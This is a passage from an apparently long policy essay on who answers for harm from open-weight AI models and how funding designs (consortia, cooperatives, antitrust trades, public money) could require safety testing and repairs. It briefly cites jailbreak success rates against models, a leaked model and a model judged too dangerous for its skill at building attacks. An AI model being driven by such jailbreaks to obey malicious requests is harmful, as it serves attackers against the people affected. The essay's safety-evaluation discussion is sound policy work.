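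No court is known to have held a funder liable for harm caused by an open model. In the closest case, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related lawsuits. Besides providing money, Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The settlement created no legal precedent, and the chatbot was not an open model. Two of the cases against OpenAI name its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant. The Foundation controls the company, which makes it easier to blame than a donor with no such power.

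Funding a model does not normally make anyone liable for it. Shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. If Nvidia had only invested in the start-up that made the clinic's model, the patient would probably have no claim against Nvidia. Nvidia could be fully liable if it had released the model itself.

A funder can still become liable through its own actions. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed or made, or who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. A company that commissioned a model from a start-up and released it under its own brand would be a manufacturer. A foundation that gave the start-up a grant probably would not, although specifying the design in detail might increase its risk of liability. This gives funders a legal reason to stay out of a model's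 design, even when closer involvement could make the model safer. Özcan and colleagues list funders and investors alongside developers as the people who build and enable advanced AI, but this is a policy view, and no court is known to have turned it into a legal duty.

### Should responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. Developers choose how to train, test and release a model. Companies that build products choose what the system can access and which actions need human approval, and users choose whether to misuse it. He compares this to road safety, in which carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drivers have separate duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar, dividing an AI system into layers and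 making whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. A company would not be liable for layers it could not control, even if it owned the finished system.

By this principle, the clinic should answer for failing to check the dosage, the firm for selling a medical tool without adequate tests, and the developer for the confusion over units. Nobel and colleagues support the last point, arguing that flaws in a model's architecture or training data are the original developer's responsibility and that downstream companies can do little about them. The Directive does not follow the principle strictly. It makes the firm liable to the patient for a defect the firm may have been unable to repair, and it excuses the volunteers who caused it. This is tough on the firm, but it gives the patient a defendant who is easy to find.

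If control means only the ability to intervene when harm occurs, a developer could reduce its responsibility under this principle by publishing the weights and giving up that ability. This is a weakness because the developer chose to publish, knowing that it could not take the model back. MacCarthy treats releasing the weights as a separate business decision that should not excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks.

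Buytaert accepts much of this. He counts the release among the choices a developer controls, and he concedes that it could be anyone's last chance to meaningfully control a very dangerous model. But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous.

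The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what a developer should foresee. A developer that publishes a model can know that people will fine-tune it, use it in medicine and fail to check its answers, even though it cannot know that a particular clinic will use it. A negligence claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the objection to Buytaert's principle is strong even for ordinary accidents.

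A developer's own safety tests are among the best evidence of what it could foresee. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since a worrying result could help a claimant. He therefore wants government institutions or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks beforehand.

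## Proposals that tie funding to responsibility

A funder could require a developer to check a model for dangers before release as a condition of funding. Four recent proposals for financing open models would create an opportunity to do this, but only one, the antitrust trade, clearly requires independent testing.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides on release | Who would probably answer for harm |
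|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of companies | The members, in shares | Not settled; the members or a body they set up | The body that coordinates the work |
| Commons | Users, through fees on commercial hosting | The members of a cooperative | The cooperative |
| Antitrust trade | The laboratories, in return for legal protection | The laboratory, once an independent evaluator passes the model | The laboratory |
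| Public funding | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | The developer |

### A consortium of companies

Lambert proposed the consortium on Interconnects in April 2026, after talking to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads the fully open Marin project. Lambert expects near-frontier models to become too expensive for most companies to fund alone, just as more companies come to depend on open models. Many of them might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. Nvidia's coalition is an early version in which one company pays most of the cost.

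If a model costs $2 billion and members pay equal shares, each member pays $200 million in a group of ten, or $40 million in a group of 50. The $200 million share is more than Ai2 spent on all its work in 2024, and the $40 million share is twice what Arcee budgeted for Trinity Large. Members would have to pay again for every new model.

A company that pays nothing gets the same weights on release day, so membership has to offer something extra. Lambert suggests some influence over development, such as the sizes of the models, and early access for building tools. These benefits may not be enough to keep members. Suppose a bank expects the model to save it $100 million and belongs to a consortium of 50 members that each pay $40 million. If the bank leaves, the others' shares rise by 2 percent, to $40.8 million, and the project almost certainly continues. The bank keeps its $40 million and still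 gets most of the savings. If ten members split the same total, each pays $200 million, and one departure raises the other shares by 11 percent, to $222 million, which might end the project. Members of a small consortium therefore have more reason to stay, but each can also pressure the rest by threatening to leave.

Lambert's instinct is that a consortium would fail. Training a model is complicated, so a team needs to control the whole process and concentrate on its own goals, but a consortium would have to serve everyone who paid. One member may want a small model for phones while another wants a large one for programming. He also expects it to take years before companies feel enough pressure to join. He still calls the consortium inevitable because he sees no other stable way to pay for open models near the frontier. That seems too strong, since companies that need such a model could fail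 to organise and instead settle for a weaker open model or pay for a closed one.

In July 2026, 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But promoting open models is cheaper than funding one. Split equally, a $2 billion model would cost each company about $54 million.

Lambert's essay covers funding but not who would test the model, approve its release or repair it afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, the coordinator of a consortium would usually have the provider's duties. Members might set up a separate company to take on those duties, which would give the public someone to complain to. But if that company spent all its money on training, an injured person could win a lawsuit and collect nothing. A reserve of 5 percent for repairs and compensation would come to $100 million, or $2 million from each of 50 members.

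Early access could also undermine the decision on whether to release a model. If 50 companies receive the weights in advance, any of them could leak a model that later fails its safety tests. The weights of the first Llama leaked soon after Meta offered them to researchers. Members could avoid this risk by using the model through a hosted service until its release.

### A commons that pays for its next model

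Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the Franco-German start-up Pleias, argues in OpenUK's July 2026 report for an AI commons, which the people who depend on it would govern and pay to maintain. She says open-source software succeeded because programmers needed little more than a laptop and time, and because the GPL, a copyleft licence, kept modified versions open. Training a capable model takes far more, and she sees no equivalent of the GPL for model weights. She compares people who build on corporate releases to tenants, because the company can withdraw what it gave. The comparison fits future models better than copies people already have.

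Stasenko proposes a licence that requires modified versions to stay open and companies that sell access to the model to pay back part of their revenue. A cooperative of users would govern the model and spend that money on training a successor, much as an energy cooperative reinvests what its customers pay.

She gives no figures, but the scheme looks hard to finance near the frontier. Moonshot reportedly asks its partners for up to 30 percent of revenue. At that rate, hosts would have to earn $6.7 billion from a $2 billion model to fund another at the same price, before competitors made the first one obsolete. Someone would also have to donate or lend the first $2 billion. A model that cost $20 million, like Trinity Large, would need only $67 million in hosting revenue. The scheme therefore seems more realistic for smaller models, like those Pleias makes.

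Collecting the fees should be easier than enforcing a ban on misuse, because large hosting companies are few and visible. But if copyright does not cover weights, a host that never signed a contract might refuse to pay. The licence would also probably not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The copyleft term should not require a hospital that fine-tunes the model on patients' notes to publish the new weights, because they may contain memorised parts of the notes. The GPL avoids a similar problem by applying only when someone distributes a modified program.

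The theory behind these schemes comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the eight features Ostrom found in lasting commons. In these commons, members know what they share and who belongs. They take in proportion to what they contribute, and those affected by a rule can help change it. Members monitor one another, punish violations according to their seriousness and have an inexpensive way to settle disputes. The state accepts their right to organise, and large commons consist of smaller ones.

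Published weights fit this description badly. Anyone can take them without contributing, and the members would have little chance to monitor or punish users. The computing power and staff needed for the next model fit much better, because the cooperative can decide who uses them. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on Ostrom's later work, notes that copying information does not use it up, but documenting, hosting and maintaining it takes labour. A commons could be a good way to organise that labour.

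Garrido-Merchán counts BigScience as a working example, but the project trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer and did not depend on revenue from running it. He lists free-riding and the shortage of computing power among the problems commons still face. Stasenko acknowledges that nobody has yet built her scheme at full scale. A cooperative that collected fees would be supplying the model commercially, so it would probably be liable under the EU's new product rules. It would then have to set aside money for claims from the revenue meant to train the next model.

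### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including Chinese companies that steal or distil their models. Competitors who work together risk breaking antitrust law, so the laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, proposes that laboratories using the safe harbour be required in return to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

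The institute, a New York think tank, mainly wants to reduce dependence on China. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent. It thinks businesses choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models irregularly, which makes it hard to plan around them. A release schedule would make planning easier, and taxpayers would not have to pay for training.

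Antitrust protection could also give the government lasting influence, which a grant rarely does. A laboratory that stopped releasing models could lose the protection. Congress could require a laboratory to investigate reported faults and publish corrections for as long as it wanted to cooperate with its competitors.

The institute admits that few models would meet its requirements. A model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property. To beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, an American laboratory would have to open a model less than about three months old, while customers were still paying to use it. Competing at hacking while staying safe enough to publish would be even harder. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Zhipu's newest model was comparable at building attacks to Mythos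 Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release. An open model that beat Zhipu's at this might well fail a strict evaluation.

The evaluator would be under pressure to pass a model that should fail, because the laboratory would need a pass to fulfil its side of the deal and a government worried about Chinese competition would also want the model released. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a laboratory keep its protection when a model fails, as long as the laboratory had made a serious attempt.

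The choice of test matters as much. The institute points out that in a 2025 CAISI study, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. This comparison is useful for a business worried about customers abusing its chatbot. For an open release, OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss would be a better starting point, because it does not rely on safeguards.

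The laboratory would remain responsible for the model after release, and most American laboratories of this size could afford to pay damages. A laboratory might argue in a negligence case that passing the evaluation proved it had taken reasonable care. Courts should accept that argument only if the evaluation covered the kind of harm that occurred.

### Public money

The House committees that investigated Chinese models also asked whether American businesses have a good alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). One figure in their report suggests that many businesses do not think they have one. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026).

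The committees' chairmen recommended a national open-weight initiative. As Uren describes it, qualified American developers would get public computing power, shared facilities for testing their models, and a lawful way to train on the outputs of American frontier models. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against the training provision. The government might also run a prize contest like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the chairmen also asked Trump to direct federal agencies to use the developers' products, which they think would make private businesses more confident in those products.

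Uren presents the testing facilities, like the computing power, as help for developers. Neither his account nor Reuters' mentions a test that models must pass before release. Officials could still require one, since they would have to decide who is "qualified". The recommendations are firmer about foreign models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want officials to evaluate Chinese models systematically and keep them out of federal contract work.

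Leaving the decision to the developer would fit existing policy. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House promises to support open models but treats the decision to release one as "fundamentally up to the developer". In the July 2026 open letter, Microsoft and other companies likewise ask for investment in shared evaluation tools, not for compulsory tests.

Federal purchasing could secure maintenance better than a research grant. An agency that relies on a model has to keep paying for support, and its contract can require the supplier to report faults, publish corrections and maintain old versions for several years. Anyone else who had downloaded the model could then use the corrections.

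Public money can also be spread too thinly to produce a strong model. In its response to the Action Plan, Interconnects warned that dividing computing power across all of academia would leave too little in any one place. If 200 universities shared $2 billion equally, each would get $10 million, half of Arcee's budget for Trinity Large. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* argued in July 2025 that a competitive American open model would require at least $100 million in public money for non-profits such as Ai2, unless commercial laboratories saw a business case for releasing one or the government compelled them to. The award Ai2 won a month later exceeded $100 million only because Nvidia supplied half of it.

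Landay, of Stanford HAI, wants universities to build leading models themselves. He argues that they can plan beyond a single product and study questions that will never earn money. He wants them to publish the code, tools and training data, or at least a description of the data detailed enough for an audit. He does not name a budget or funder, or propose a safety test before release. Instead, he relies on inspection, since anyone could examine a fully open model and hold it accountable.

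Inspection would help with a fault like the confusion between milligrams and micrograms, because researchers could search the training data for its cause. But they could not make the university retrain the model. If they could start looking only after the release, a warning about hacking skills would also come too late. Landay's proposal would need a separate test before release and money for repairs afterwards.

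### Terms that come close

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes close to requiring a risk assessment, because the winner must comply with the AI Act and its model will probably be large enough to need safety testing. The Act would require that testing even without the prize. The winner must also publish the weights, which could conflict with its safety duties if the tests found serious risks.

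Some funders already pay for work that continues after a release. The NSF and Nvidia award to Ai2, for example, includes a little money for collecting scientists' reports on the models. This is closer to user research than to a maintenance contract, but it lets users report faults while Ai2 still has money to fix them. The Swiss universities promised users regular updates to the privacy filter for Apertus, but this promise is not known to be a condition of their funding.

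Many grant agreements are private, so it is unclear whether any funder pays only after a model has passed an independent test. A funder could hold back part of the money. For a $2 billion model, it might pay $1.8 billion during training, then pay the remaining $200 million over the three years after release if the developer investigated faults and published corrections. The funder would then keep some of the leverage that donors normally lose when a grant ends. To avoid penalizing honest testing, the funder should also pay the $200 million if the developer keeps a model closed because tests show it is dangerous, and protects the weights from theft.

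### Would developers go elsewhere?

Developers who dislike a condition may look for money or models elsewhere. In an article on screening AI models for tampering, War on the Rocks warns that each compliance requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, possibly in China. Just Security similarly argues that if the United States restricted open models, most governments, universities and start-ups would build on Chinese models because they cannot build a frontier model, and the United States would become a less obvious place for AI developers to work.

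These warnings concern regulation. A funding condition is milder because a developer can turn down the money, but that also means it works only if the developer cannot easily get equivalent support elsewhere. Nvidia can replace a small foundation grant, but it cannot offer antitrust protection or a federal contract, and few companies could match free time on a national supercomputer. Governments therefore have more room to set conditions than foundations do. They would still have to keep the tests short, because businesses may adopt a free Chinese model while an American one spends six months in review.

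None of the four designs would bind Zhipu or Moonshot. A funder can refuse to pay for a dangerous model but cannot stop others from publishing one. The objection is therefore strongest when a funder applies a demanding test to a model no more dangerous than those already available. But if a model would be the first of its kind that anyone could download, the risk of losing it to another funder is worth taking, because that funder might also refuse.

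### Who is in charge when control is shared?

Shared control creates a different problem, because members can blame one another for a bad release. In a consortium of 50, each has only 2 percent of the votes. A cooperative with thousands of members may need weeks to reach a decision, while a serious flaw needs attention within hours. Garrido-Merchán follows Ostrom in preferring several overlapping centres of authority to a single one. This works well for decisions that members can correct later, such as which languages the next model should cover, but they cannot reverse a decision to publish weights.

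Members could instead vote on what to train and put one organisation in charge of testing, release and repairs. An outside evaluator could have a veto over the release. The organisation in charge would need a budget that members could not cut off during a dispute. Members would also have to agree at the start that each might pay $40 million for a model that is never released.
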